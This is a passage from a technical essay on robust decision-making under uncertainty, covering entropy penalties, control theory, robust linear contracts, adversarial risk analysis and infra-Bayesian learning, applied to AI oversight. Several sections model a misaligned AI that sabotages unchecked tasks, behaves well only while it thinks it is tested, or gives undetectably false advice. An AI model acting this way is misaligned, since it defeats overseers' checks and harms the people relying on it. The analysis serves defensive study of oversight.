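| Reference probability of losing 1,000,000 | Value at *θ* = 50 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | about −999,770 |
| One in a billion | about −998,964 |
| 0 | 0 |

Cutting the probability from one in 100 to one in a billion changes almost nothing, but cutting it to zero removes the concern. An opponent with a fixed budget responds less sharply. With a budget of 0.077, it can raise one in a billion to about 0.5 percent, but it still cannot raise a probability of zero.

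Contamination sets avoid this weakness because the free 5 percent can go to any listed possibility, even one to which the best guess gives zero probability. Hansen and Sargent's opponent would not help the developer whose single prior ruled out sabotage, whatever the penalty, but a contamination set would at least make that developer take sabotage into account once it was on the list.

H-infinity control has a related limit. The opponent can choose a disturbance of any size, subject to a penalty that grows with the size, but the disturbance enters only where the engineer included it in the equations. If those equations include wind acting on a drone's body but assume perfect position readings, the guarantee does not cover a corrupted position sensor.

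### Agents that pay for leaving a default policy

The same mathematics applies to an agent's own choice of actions. Some designers give an agent a *default policy*, which assigns a probability to each action, and penalize the agent in proportion to the relative entropy between its own policy and the default. AI developers use such penalties in training. Ortega and Lee (2014) prove in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that such an agent behaves exactly as if it were playing against an imaginary adversary.

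In this game, the agent first chooses a probability for each action. The adversary then reduces the payoff of each action. For each reduction, it incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with the size of the reduction and in proportion to the action's probability under the default policy. It therefore makes the largest reductions to actions that the agent takes much more often than the default policy would.

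Suppose the default policy takes a shortcut 1 percent of the time, and the shortcut is worth 100 while the usual action is worth 0. If the agent's objective subtracts 20 for each unit of relative entropy from the default policy, the agent takes the shortcut about 60 percent of the time. The adversary's best reply is to reduce the shortcut's payoff by 100 more than the usual action's, so both have the same net payoff. Ortega and Lee show that, in general, every action has the same net payoff at the solution. If the agent always took the shortcut, the adversary would reduce its payoff further, so the agent randomizes to protect itself.

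The 60 percent matches the figure in the earlier table at *θ* = 20 because both calculations tilt a 1 percent probability by the same factor. But a probability of zero has opposite effects in the two cases. A decision-maker whose reference model gives a disaster zero probability ignores it, while an agent whose default policy gives an action zero probability never takes it, however large the reward. This is because the adversary can reduce the reward for that action without limit and without using any of its budget.

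Ortega and Lee's adversary is an interpretation of the formula, much as Gilboa and Schmeidler's set of priors is an interpretation of someone's choices. The adversary sets costs by comparing the agent's policy with the default policy and has no information about which actions are harmful. If the default policy often takes a harmful action, the penalty encourages the agent to keep taking it.

### Perrier's proposal and a test of it

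Perrier argues that alignment research lacks formal guarantees. He observes that developers test a system or pay people to attack it, which gives them evidence about the conditions they tried but no proof about others. He proposes that researchers write down the system's dynamics and derive limits on its behavior, as control engineers do. He also divides AI systems into ten layers, from computer hardware to social institutions, and asks what people can measure and control at each one.

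Perrier's worked example treats training as a control problem. The state is the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The control input is the update to those weights, and the noise comes from training on random samples of data. A safety score, such as a measure of toxic language, is a linear function of the weights plus more noise. Perrier derives the controller that keeps the score close to its target at the lowest expected cost.

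This is an LQG controller, the type for which Doyle found no guaranteed margins. It is optimal if the score is a linear function of the weights and the noise is Gaussian, but this optimality guarantees nothing if those assumptions are slightly wrong. The example therefore lacks the kind of guarantee that Perrier finds missing elsewhere. In his primer on control theory, he also mentions H-infinity methods, which address worst-case disturbances directly. Applying them to a language-model agent, such as a system that writes and runs code for a company, would require specifying a plant, a disturbance and a norm.

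| | Drone in wind | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | Equations of flight | The network, its tools, and the computers and people it affects |
| Disturbance | Gusts | Misleading inputs, or the agent's own actions if it is misaligned |
| Norm | Energy of the gusts and of the flight errors | No general measure of the size of a message or a harm |

The plant, here the network, is in some ways better known than a drone, because developers have an exact record of its arithmetic and can run as many copies as they like, while nobody has an exact record of the air a drone flies through. But developers have no short set of equations that predicts the network's behavior with a known error bound, and they have even less for predicting the people who interact with it. Perrier replies to such objections that stochastic and robust control exist to handle uncertainty and that even approximate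 models can give useful bounds, but an approximate model gives a worst-case bound only if someone can also bound its error.

Misleading text from a website is naturally modeled as a disturbance because it comes from outside the plant, but a misaligned agent is part of the plant. Engineers could redraw the boundary, treating the agent's actions as the disturbance and the surrounding computers, permissions and monitors as the plant. They would then no longer need a model of the agent, but would have to know everything its actions could do to the rest of the system.

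The norm, which measures the size of a disturbance, is the hardest part to supply. An H-infinity guarantee is useful because large damage requires a large disturbance. This doesn't hold for text, where a command that deletes a database can be as short as one that reads it. Relative entropy measures how unusual an action is, and making a one-in-a-million action certain takes about 13.8 nats whether the action is harmless or catastrophic.

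Perrier's approach works better when causing harm requires a resource that people can measure. If a payment system enforces a limit of $100, the agent cannot spend more than that, whatever it is trying to do. Limits on memory, electricity and network access, which belong to his lower layers, work in a similar way. Nobody has a comparable unit for harms such as persuading an employee to approve a dangerous change, so engineers have no ratio to minimize.

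## When the opponent is a real agent

Real agents, such as burglars, contractors and misaligned AI systems, have aims of their own, unlike nature or the control engineer's imagined opponent. They do what serves those aims, which may not be what hurts the decision-maker most. They may also see the decision before they act, and they can respond when the decision-maker changes a defense.

### Who moves first and what stays hidden

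In matching pennies, two players, Even and Odd, each turn a penny to heads or tails. Even wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Even's worst case depends on what Odd knows before choosing.

| What Odd knows | Even always plays heads | Even plays heads 60 percent of the time | Even tosses a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even's method, but not the result | −1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| The result | −1 | −1 | −1 |

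If Even tosses a fair coin, Odd gains nothing by knowing that. John von Neumann proved a general version of this in 1928. In any game with finitely many moves where one player's gain is the other's loss, which player announces their probabilities first makes no difference, as long as the result of the draw stays hidden.

An overseer who has time to check only one of an AI's two tasks is in the same position as the guard with two doors. If the overseer chooses the task by a secret coin toss, they will catch sabotage of one task half the time, but the toss gives no protection if the AI can tell which task they will check.

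Fudenberg and Liang describe a related model by Chen and colleagues (2024), in which people mix tests with real tasks without revealing which is which. If the people can run enough tests and the AI has an imperfect memory, they get the best possible result. A misaligned AI either slips up eventually or behaves well to avoid detection.

### Opponents with aims of their own

In matching pennies, Odd wins whatever Even loses, so Odd's best reply is always the worst one for Even. In such a game the maxmin value is exact, because a skilled opponent will prevent the decision-maker from getting more. Most opponents want something other than the decision-maker's loss. Suppose a homeowner can cancel a building job, for a payoff of 0, or let a contractor into the house.

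| Contractor's action | Owner's payoff | Contractor's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Do the job well | 6 | 5 |
| Cut corners | 1 | 7 |
| Wreck the house | −100 | −20 |

Under maxmin the owner cancels, because the contractor could wreck the house. But a contractor who follows the payoffs in the table will cut corners, so going ahead is worth 1. The worst case, −100, is still a valid lower bound on going ahead, but it is 101 below what the owner would get from this contractor. To rely on the higher figure, the owner has to know what the contractor wants, and an owner who is wrong about this has no guarantee of getting 1.

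### Paying an agent whose options are unknown

In the contractor example, the owner knows everything the contractor could do. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) studies a principal who knows what an agent wants but only some of what the agent can do. The agent wants as much pay as possible for as little effort. The principal sees the agent's output but not the action that produced it. The uncertainty set contains every list of actions that includes the known ones. The principal offers a contract that sets the pay for each level of output, and the agent then picks the action it likes best from the true list.

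Suppose one known action yields an expected output of 100 and costs the agent 25 in effort. If the principal offers half of the output, the principal is sure to get at least 25 on average:

1. The known action gives the agent 50 in expected pay, or 25 after the cost of effort.
2. The agent will choose a different action only if it is worth at least 25 as well.
3. Effort never costs less than zero, so the agent's expected pay is at least 25.
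4. The principal keeps as much as the agent receives, so the principal also expects at least 25.

The argument holds whatever the unknown actions are. The principal cannot count on more than 25 from this contract, because the agent might have an effortless way to produce 50. That action would be worth 25 to the agent, as much as the known action, and the principal would get 25 instead of 50.

If the agent's share is *s*, the guarantee is (1 − *s*)(100 − 25/*s*).

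| Agent's share | Agent's payoff from the known action | Principal's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 11.7 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.7 | 45 | 19.3 |
| 0.9 | 65 | 7.2 |

The best share is the square root of the cost divided by the output, √(25/100), or one half. A principal certain that the agent had no other actions could offer just over a quarter and keep almost 75. But that contract guarantees almost nothing, because the agent would gain so little from the known action that an effortless action with almost no output would be just as attractive.

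The shape of the contract matters as well as the amount. Suppose the known action always yields 100, and the principal pays a bonus of 50 for any output of at least 50. The agent still gets 50 for the known action. But if the agent can produce exactly 50 without effort, it can earn the whole bonus that way and leave the principal with nothing.

Carroll proves that no contract has a better guarantee than the best *linear* contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of output. All the principal knows for certain about the agent's behavior is a lower limit on the agent's payoff, and the principal needs a contract under which this implies a lower limit on the principal's own payoff. For any other contract, Carroll finds the combination of expected output and pay that is worst for the principal, then draws a straight line through that point that never lies below the original pay. Paying the agent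 according to this line gives the principal at least as good a guarantee. The principal can then remove any fixed payment without changing what the agent does.

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) gives another version, in which the principal knows every action's cost and average output but not how the output varies around that average. A linear contract again has the best worst-case guarantee.

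In Carroll's result, the guarantee is the same even if the agent has at most one unknown action, provided it could be any action at all. The principal could not expect the same result if unknown actions had to be similar to known ones.

The order of moves matters here too. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a principal can often improve the guarantee by choosing the agent's share at random. In the example, the best method draws a share between 0 and about 0.62 and raises the guarantee from 25 to about 38. The agent sees the share before acting, but nature must choose the set of possible actions before the draw. If nature chooses after the draw, the guarantee is 25 again.

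Kambhampati and colleagues think randomizing over contracts should help when the agent's possible actions depend on physical facts, such as the available technology, because the choice of contract cannot change those facts. Randomizing would help less against an agent that looks for ways around whichever contract it receives, because the actions it finds would depend on that contract.

### What the guarantee needs

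The principal needs a truthful measure of output, since an agent that can falsify the record gets paid for producing nothing. Output must also have a lower limit. Suppose the principal assumes that output cannot fall below zero, but the agent has an action that takes no effort, yields 100 slightly more than half the time, and otherwise loses 1,000. The agent is paid 50 when output is 100, and pay cannot be negative, so the agent expects slightly more than 25 from this action and chooses it. The principal expects to lose about 475.

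Carroll notes that the limit does not have to be zero. A principal who knows that the worst possible output is −1,000 can pay the agent a share of the amount by which output exceeds −1,000. But the best share, about 15 percent, guarantees the principal only about −207, so a principal who cares only about the worst case would rather not hire anyone.

Apart from pay, the agent must also have little to gain from harmful actions. If an unknown action could be worth as much as 11 to the agent before pay, the best share rises to 0.6 and the guarantee falls to 16. If it could be worth 75 or more, no contract guarantees the principal anything. Carroll therefore considers the model unsuitable for agents who might steal all of the output. It likewise fits a misaligned AI poorly, because developers do not know how much such a system would gain, by its own standards, from something other than the reward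 they control.

### Taking advice from an AI that may be hostile

Fudenberg and Liang drop the assumption that the principal knows what the agent wants. In a 2025 version of their model, the AI advises the designer instead of selecting the patients itself:

1. The designer gives the AI an additional attribute of the patients, such as their diet or recent travel, without knowing how it relates to treatment success.
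2. The AI, which knows the true relationship, reports how often the treatment works for patients with and without the attribute.
3. The designer checks that the report fits the known overall success rate, then treats every group for which the reported rate is at least one half.

Suppose a treatment works for 40 percent of patients, and treating someone is again worth 1 if it works and −1 if it fails. Without the AI, the designer treats nobody and gets 0. Now the designer gives the AI data on an attribute that 40 percent of patients have. In the best case, these are exactly the patients who benefit, and the AI reports this truthfully. The designer treats them and gets 0.4.

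In the worst case, the attribute is just as informative, but the AI lies. It reports that the treatment never works for patients with the attribute and works for two thirds of the others. Two thirds of 60 percent is 40 percent, which matches the known success rate, so the designer cannot detect the lie. The designer therefore treats the 60 percent without the attribute, none of whom benefit, and gets −0.6.

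The designer can limit the harm by choosing a rarer attribute. If slightly fewer than 20 percent of patients have it, the AI can no longer persuade the designer to treat everyone else. That would require at least half of the others to benefit, and since they make up more than 80 percent of patients, the overall success rate would have to be above 40 percent. The AI can then influence only the treatment of the small group, so the best case is about 0.2 and the worst about −0.2.

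As in the authors' other examples, the designer scores each choice by a weighted average of its best and worst cases.

| Share of patients with the attribute | Best case | Worst case | Best choice if the weight on the worst case is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent ("trust") | 0.4 | −0.6 | below 1/3 |
| Just under 20 percent ("hedge") | about 0.2 | about −0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| No attribute ("distrust") | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |

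These three points define the *frontier*, the combinations for which the designer cannot raise the best case without lowering the worst case. Moving from distrust to hedge lowers the worst case by as much as it raises the best case. Moving from hedge to trust raises the best case by another 0.2 but lowers the worst case by another 0.4, because the AI can then choose which of two groups the designer will treat.

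If the treatment works for less than a third of patients, the AI does not have this choice, and the frontier is a straight line from distrust to trust. The designer can limit the harm to any level by isolating a group of that size. For example, if the treatment works for 30 percent of patients and the designer will accept mistreating at most 10 percent, the attribute should single out no more than 10 percent. The AI cannot get the other 90 percent treated, because that would require a success rate of at least 45 percent.

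When the designer already has data on several groups of patients, the right amount of trust differs from group to group. Fudenberg and Liang consider a hospital where the treatment works for 65 percent of one group and 52 percent of another. The designer should start to hedge when the weight on the worst case reaches 0.125 in the 65 percent group and about 0.48 in the 52 percent group. Hedging gives up more in the 52 percent group because it lets the AI influence the treatment of only 4 percent of those patients, compared with 30 percent in the other group.

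A designer who can also limit how informative the attribute is can use the AI in more cases. If the treatment works for 30 percent of patients, the designer benefits from the AI as long as the weight on the worst case is below about 0.71, rather than below 0.5. At intermediate weights, the best attributes can show with certainty that a patient needs treatment, but never that a patient doesn't.

The model covers a single decision and an AI that is either fully aligned or fully hostile, and Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment to later work. They suggest that the weight on the worst case could represent the probability that the AI is misaligned. This requires a further assumption, because the best case depends on both an aligned AI and an attribute related to treatment success.

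### Putting probabilities on the opponent

If the weight is a probability, the designer treats the AI's aims like any other uncertain fact. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, explored this approach for games in general. A player assigns probabilities to the opponent's actions and maximizes expected utility. The opponent's interests then matter only through those probabilities, so it seems unimportant whether they are directly opposed to the player's.

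The game theorist John Harsanyi objected in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that this throws away the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational.

*Adversarial risk analysis* uses some of that information by deriving the probabilities from the opponent's own decision problem. According to *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019), Ríos Insua and colleagues introduced it in 2009 for areas such as cybersecurity and counterterrorism. Unlike standard game theory, it advises only one player and does not assume that the players know each other's beliefs. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, describe a procedure for an attacker who sees the defense first:

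1. The analyst lists what the attacker might want, believe and be able to do, and assigns probabilities to whatever is uncertain.
2. The analyst simulates many attackers from this description and works out each one's best attack against each defense.
3. The frequency of each attack becomes its probability.
4. The defender chooses the defense with the highest expected utility.

For example, suppose a company can protect either its customer database or its payment server, and any attack on the unprotected one succeeds. The analyst thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the attacker wants money and a 10 percent chance that they want customer data. The attacker gives up if the target they want is protected.

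| | Loss if the attacker wants money | Loss if the attacker wants data | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the database | 6 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Protect the payment server | 0 | 10 | 1 |

A defender using minimax would protect the database, because the largest possible loss is then 6 instead of 10. A defender using adversarial risk analysis would protect the payment server, because the expected loss is then 1 instead of 5.4. If the probabilities are reasonable, the minimax choice raises the expected loss by 4.4.

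### An opponent more capable than the analyst

Banks and colleagues complain that game theory leads to pessimistic and expensive defenses because it assumes a ruthless opponent with perfect logic and unlimited computing power. Their objection to assuming perfect logic is much weaker if the opponent is more capable than the analyst, because such an opponent is more likely than an ordinary criminal to find the best reply. Their objection to assuming ruthlessness still applies, since a capable agent doesn't necessarily want to cause harm.

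A more capable opponent also makes the analyst's simulations less reliable. The analyst must work out each simulated attacker's best move, so the simulations omit any attack the analyst fails to find. If the analyst is sure that one attack is always worse for the attacker than another, the procedure gives the worse attack a probability of zero. A mistake about what an attacker values can therefore remove a real threat from the calculation.

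An opponent may also predict the analyst's reasoning. Suppose Odd has played heads 60 percent of the time in past games of matching pennies. Even expects this to continue and always plays heads, for an expected gain of 0.2. But if Odd foresees this, Odd plays tails and Even loses 1 every time. Even should toss a coin instead if the chance of facing such an opponent is above one in six. Odd may have deliberately favored heads in the past games to mislead Even.

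Even could try to think one step further ahead, but so could Odd. Banks and colleagues suggest that the analyst stop when there is no more information about what the opponent expects, and treat the remaining possibilities as equally uncertain. They report that people rarely reason more than two levels deep, except in highly structured games such as chess. This evidence about people is little reason to expect the same limit in a capable AI system.

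A weak chess player cannot predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict that the grandmaster will win. An analyst can similarly assign probabilities to the opponent's possible aims and assume that the opponent will find the best way to pursue whichever one it has. In the server example, the analyst might add an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible. This attacker causes a loss of 6 if the company protects the database and 10 if it protects the payment server. The company should switch to protecting the database only if the probability of facing such an attacker is above about 52 percent.

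This approach keeps the decision from depending entirely on the most hostile aim, but the analyst still needs to know what the opponent can do. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) offers a method for deciding whether to delegate to an AI when its alignment, accuracy and reach are uncertain. It treats reach separately because an AI that can do more may face different decisions, as well as make better or worse ones. In the server example, if the attacker can copy customer data from a forgotten backup, protecting the database does not prevent the theft, so the loss of 0 in the table would be wrong.

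## Infra-Bayesianism and learning when no hypothesis is true

An AI system that acts in the open world cannot run an exact model of that world, because the world contains the system itself, along with people and machines that may be more complex than it is. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to work out what such a system can still learn and what anyone can guarantee about its behavior.

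### What a Bayesian learner needs

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, gives each one a prior probability, and updates them by Bayes' rule. If the true hypothesis is on the list with a prior probability above zero, the learner's predictions eventually match what happens. Gelb (2025) explains in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that this guarantee no longer holds when the problem is *non-realizable*, meaning no hypothesis on the list is exactly true.

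In one of her examples, a learner predicts coin tosses and assumes that the coin has a fixed but unknown bias. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, it gives heads a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If the coin alternates between heads and tails, the prediction settles at one half, which is the best that any fixed bias can do. If the results instead come in runs that double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on), the learner ends each long run giving that run's outcome a probability of about two thirds. It then favors the wrong outcome for roughly the first third of the next run, and each of these periods is about twice as long as the one before.

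Something similar can happen to any learner. If each new bit in a sequence is the one the learner thinks less likely, the learner will favor the wrong bit every time. Producing the sequence takes little more computation than the learner uses, so a somewhat more capable agent could do it.

A commenter on Gelb's post doubted that complexity has to be an obstacle, because a learner can sometimes tell two hypotheses apart with one well-chosen question, even if it could never compute everything that either predicts. Kosoy agreed but considered such cases contrived. She found it extremely implausible that anyone could write down a list of hypotheses that was feasible to learn from and included an exact description of the universe.

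Gelb also describes a bet that exploits a Bayesian called Bob. There are two yes-or-no questions, and all four combinations of answers are equally likely. An agent called Omega asks Bob one of the questions, and he can bet yes, bet no or decline. He wins $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong. Omega knows the answers and can predict how Bob would bet on each question.

Bob assumes that his bet does not affect the answer. So whichever question he hears, he must give yes or no a probability of at least one half, and one of the bets looks worth at least 5 cents. But he would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, Omega asks a question that he will get wrong, so he loses 47.5 cents per round on average.

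An infra-Bayesian agent considers every way Omega might choose the question. Whatever betting plan it adopts, at least one of these ways gives it an expected loss, so it declines to bet and gets 0. Bob could also protect himself by believing that his bet influences the right answer, but that would be a strange belief about cause and effect. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need this belief or any knowledge of how Omega makes predictions.

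### Why the agent does not fear everything

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, the hypothesis that every second bit is zero contains every distribution in which those bits are zero, whatever it implies about the other bits. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. The robot can describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well with fixed probabilities, but it can describe people only with a set of distributions, partly because they may react to what it did earlier.

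For each hypothesis, the agent finds a policy's lowest expected payoff in the set. It averages these worst-case values using an ordinary prior over the hypotheses and chooses the policy with the highest average.

Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1. The agent assigns 95 percent probability to a hypothesis under which action A pays 0.6 and action B pays 0.5, and 5 percent to a hypothesis under which anything might happen. The worst case under the second hypothesis is 0 for both actions, so A scores 0.57 and B scores 0.475. The agent chooses A, as it would have without the second hypothesis. A possible disaster that the agent can do nothing about has no effect on its choice.

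This mixture is mathematically equivalent to a contamination set with a free share of 5 percent, so a large enough loss can still determine the agent's choice if only one action risks it. Whether the agent is too cautious to act therefore depends on which hypotheses its designers include and the probability they assign to each.

Learning also limits the pessimism. If nature picks a coin's bias once, the agent can estimate it from past tosses and bet accordingly. But if nature can change the bias before every toss, the agent cannot use past tosses to predict the next one and has to prepare for the worst. Kosoy informally describes the agent as assuming the worst only about things it cannot know, rather than about everything it does not know yet.

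One reader asked why the agent should assume the worst case within a hypothesis instead of, say, the best. Kosoy answered that only the worst case provides a guarantee. If the true environment satisfies a hypothesis the agent can learn, the agent will get at least the payoff this hypothesis guarantees in the long run.

The guarantee still requires some hypothesis to be true. Designers can always meet this requirement by including the hypothesis that anything might happen, but the guarantee is then vacuous. A useful guarantee requires a true hypothesis that rules something out. This is much weaker than requiring an exact description of the world, but designers can still fail to meet it.

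### How updating every prior can undo a plan

An agent with a set of priors also needs a way to learn from evidence. If it updates every prior in the set by Bayes' rule, it may abandon its plan, like the person who switched from black to red after hearing that the ball was not yellow. An agent is *dynamically consistent* if updating never leads it to abandon its plan.

A variant of a game that Kosoy and Appel use shows the problem. An agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then must answer "heads" or "tails" without randomizing. The agent is in one of two environments and has no probability for which one.

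| Coin | Answer | Payoff in environment 1 | Payoff in environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 1 | 0.1 |
| Heads | Tails | 0 | 1 |
| Tails | Heads | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tails | Tails | 1 | 0.5 |

If the coin lands tails, answering "tails" is at least as good in both environments. The agent therefore only has to decide what to answer if the coin lands heads.

- **Always answer "tails".** The expected payoff is 0.5 in environment 1 and 0.75 in environment 2, so the worst case is 0.5.
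- **Match the coin.** The expected payoff is 1 in environment 1 and 0.3 in environment 2, so the worst case is 0.3.

Under maxmin, the agent plans to answer "tails" whatever happens. The coin then lands heads, which had probability one half in both environments, so Bayes' rule favors neither. Answering "heads" now yields at least 0.1, while answering "tails" might yield 0. The agent therefore switches to "heads" and ends up matching the coin, the plan it had rejected.

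The plan looked better at the start because the agent would do well in environment 1 if the coin landed tails, so it could accept a poor result there if the coin landed heads. Once the agent has seen heads and updated its priors, it no longer takes into account what would have happened on tails.

### Keeping the value of branches that did not happen

Kosoy and Appel fix this by recording the missing value. They represent each distribution in the set by a pair (*m*, *b*). *m* gives each possible history a weight, which is like a probability except that the weights need not add up to 1. *b* is a number called the *offset*, which starts at zero. A plan's value under the pair is the weighted sum of its payoffs over all histories, plus *b*.

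When the agent makes an observation *L*, the pair changes as follows:

(*m*, *b*) becomes (*m* restricted to *L*, *b* + *m*((1 − *L*)*g*)).

In this formula, *L* equals 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for all others, and *g* is the payoff of each history under the agent's plan. The agent removes the weight of every history it has ruled out and adds to the offset the expected payoff its plan would have earned in those histories.

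In the coin game, the agent sees the coin land heads. Each environment keeps a weight of 0.5 for that result. The agent had planned to answer "tails" if the coin landed tails, so it adds 0.5 × 1 to the offset for environment 1 and 0.5 × 0.5 to the offset for environment 2.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | 0.5 | 0.25 | |
| Answer "heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.3 | 0.3 |
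| Answer "tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The worst cases are the same as before the toss, so the agent keeps to its plan. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, a final step shifts and rescales the values so that a guaranteed payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed payoff of 1 is worth 1, which does not change the ranking of the answers.

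The reduced weights also reflect how well each distribution predicted the evidence. Suppose one distribution assigned an observation a probability of 50 percent and another assigned it 1 percent. If the agent updates both by Bayes' rule and then takes the worst case, it treats them as equally credible. Under the new rule, the second distribution has a fiftieth of the first's weight, so the agent's next choice has much less effect on the value under the second distribution. Without the offset, that value could never exceed 0.01, and the second distribution would usually be the worst case because its weight was so small.

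The disadvantage is that the agent's choices now depend on events that can no longer happen. Kosoy and Appel accept this drawback, one of the two that Siniscalchi described, so that the agent doesn't abandon its earlier plans. The update also uses the agent's payoffs, so two agents with the same evidence but different goals may end up with different offsets.

A reader of Kosoy and Appel's work asked why the agent should defer to its earlier self. Kosoy replied that one could ask the same about Bayes' rule. She added that researchers define the guarantees they want from a learning algorithm relative to its starting beliefs, so an algorithm designed to meet them should stay consistent with those beliefs. This is a good reason for a designer who wants a guarantee, but it would not persuade someone who thinks the agent's later judgment is better.

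### Checking the update against the 1993 paper

The update rule is the best test of the charge that safety researchers have rediscovered known theory, because Kosoy has said that the correct rule was already in the literature. She pointed to *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993) and said that its result is equivalent, although it describes beliefs as rankings of acts. In her view, infra-Bayesianism is new mainly because it combines sets of probabilities with reinforcement learning theory, which studies agents that learn by trial and reward.

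In *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, Pires (2002) summarizes the older approach. Suppose a person learns that event *E* has happened and wants to compare acts *f* and *g*. They choose a third act, *h*, and pretend that *f* and *g* would both have led to the same outcome as *h* if *E* had not happened. They then compare these altered acts using their original preferences.

If *h* is the agent's own plan, this is the infra-Bayesian update, because the offset is the expected payoff of *h* in the cases that *E* rules out. Kosoy is therefore right about the general form of the rule, but Gilboa and Schmeidler recommended a different *h*. They preferred to assume that the agent would have received the best possible prize if *E* had not happened, which they thought suited a pessimist. The agent then keeps only the priors that gave *E* the highest probability and updates those by Bayes' rule.

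In the coin game, the choice of *h* determines whether the agent keeps to its plan.

| Assumed payoff if the coin had landed tails | Worst case of answering "heads" | Worst case of answering "tails" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prize, 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 | Heads |
| Worst prize, 0 | 0.05 | 0 | Heads |
| Whatever the answer is now worth | 0.10 | 0 | Heads |
| Whatever the plan would have paid | 0.30 | 0.50 | Tails |

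The third row gives the same values as updating every prior, and only the method in the last row preserves the plan. Pires derives updating every prior from an axiom and defends it by arguing that a cautious person should not discard a prior without being sure it is wrong.

Gilboa and Schmeidler had a technical reason not to settle on the last row. They worked with *Choquet expected utility*, a theory in which the weights that represent beliefs need not add up like probabilities. Wang (2003), in *Conditional preferences and updating*, reports their result that if the updated preferences must also fit this theory, *h* can yield only the best or the worst outcome. Horie (2007), in *A General Update Rule for Convex Capacities*, gives the same restriction. Kosoy and Appel avoid this restriction by allowing a wider class of beliefs, in which each distribution can have an offset.

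Economists had found other ways to keep plans consistent. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, object that the 1993 rule and updating every prior both lead people to abandon plans. Their own rules apply Bayes' rule to only some of the priors, and the person's plan determines which ones.

In their example, an urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black, between 30 and 50 are red, and the rest are yellow. A person learns that the drawn ball is not yellow and has to bet on black or red. If they update every prior, the chance of black lies between 4/9 and 4/7. If yellow would have paid nothing, they had planned to bet on black, and they can keep only the priors that now give black a chance of at least one half. If yellow would have paid the prize, they had planned to bet on red, and they can keep only the priors that now give black a chance of at most one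 half. The same evidence therefore leads to different beliefs, depending on what yellow would have paid. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* extends this approach to other models, including the smooth ambiguity rule and Hansen and Sargent's.

The charge of rediscovery is therefore largely correct about the update. The offset makes it convenient to calculate with a rule that economists had already defined, and they had achieved dynamic consistency in another way. Kosoy has also said that she is not sure the update rule was necessary for the results on learning, since good learning algorithms matter more in practice. The case for novelty depends on the results on learning.

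### Robust Markov decision processes

Operations researchers had already combined worst-case reasoning with decisions made over many steps. In a *Markov decision process*, an agent's current state and action determine the probabilities of its next state and reward. In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published versions in which these probabilities are uncertain. In a *robust Markov decision process*, each action in each state has a set of possible distributions over the next state, and the agent prepares for the worst one.

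In the standard version, nature can choose a different member of the set at every step. The agent can therefore work backward from the last step, and what it would have earned had events gone differently doesn't affect its choice. This makes plans consistent without an offset, but it can weaken the guarantee. In the coin game, nature would pick the environment after the coin lands. The agent would plan from the start to match the coin and would keep to that plan, but it could count on only 0.3. It could count on 0.5 in the original game because a single environment applied to both results of the toss.

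Appel and Kosoy add that most research on learning in robust Markov decision processes assumes that the agent trains in a simulation. The uncertainty set then contains every model within some distance of the simulation, so the simulation has the same role as Hansen and Sargent's reference model. The assumption makes sense for a robot that trains in software before it enters a factory, but it requires an accurate simulation that the agent can learn exactly. Appel and Kosoy want the agent to learn directly from a world for which nobody has such a simulation.

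Kosoy and Appel also want to cover environments that respond to an agent's policy and not just to its actions. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already guessed what the agent will do. In one version, a transparent box holds $1, and an opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only the opaque box. Otherwise the opaque box is empty.

Kosoy and Appel handle a perfect predictor by treating each possible prediction as a separate environment. As a mathematical device, they assign an infinite reward to any case in which the prediction is wrong. Nature picks the environment that is worst for the agent, so it never picks a wrong prediction. An agent that takes only the opaque box then gets $10, and an agent that takes both gets $1.

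*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents* includes a test with imperfect predictors. The agent correctly took only the opaque box when the predictor was right more than 55 percent of the time, and took both boxes when the predictor was right less often. But the agent was given every payoff and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the test involved neither learning nor ambiguity.

### Regret bounds for learning a constraint

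In Appel and Kosoy's model, an agent repeatedly chooses an action, makes an observation and receives a reward. Each hypothesis assigns a set of possible distributions to each action. Nature can choose a different member of the set every round and can take everything the agent has done into account. The agent does not know which hypotheses are true.

An agent's *maxmin regret* is the amount by which its expected total reward falls short of a benchmark. For a true hypothesis, the benchmark is the highest worst-case reward of any action, multiplied by the number of rounds. If the regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average shortfall per round approaches zero.

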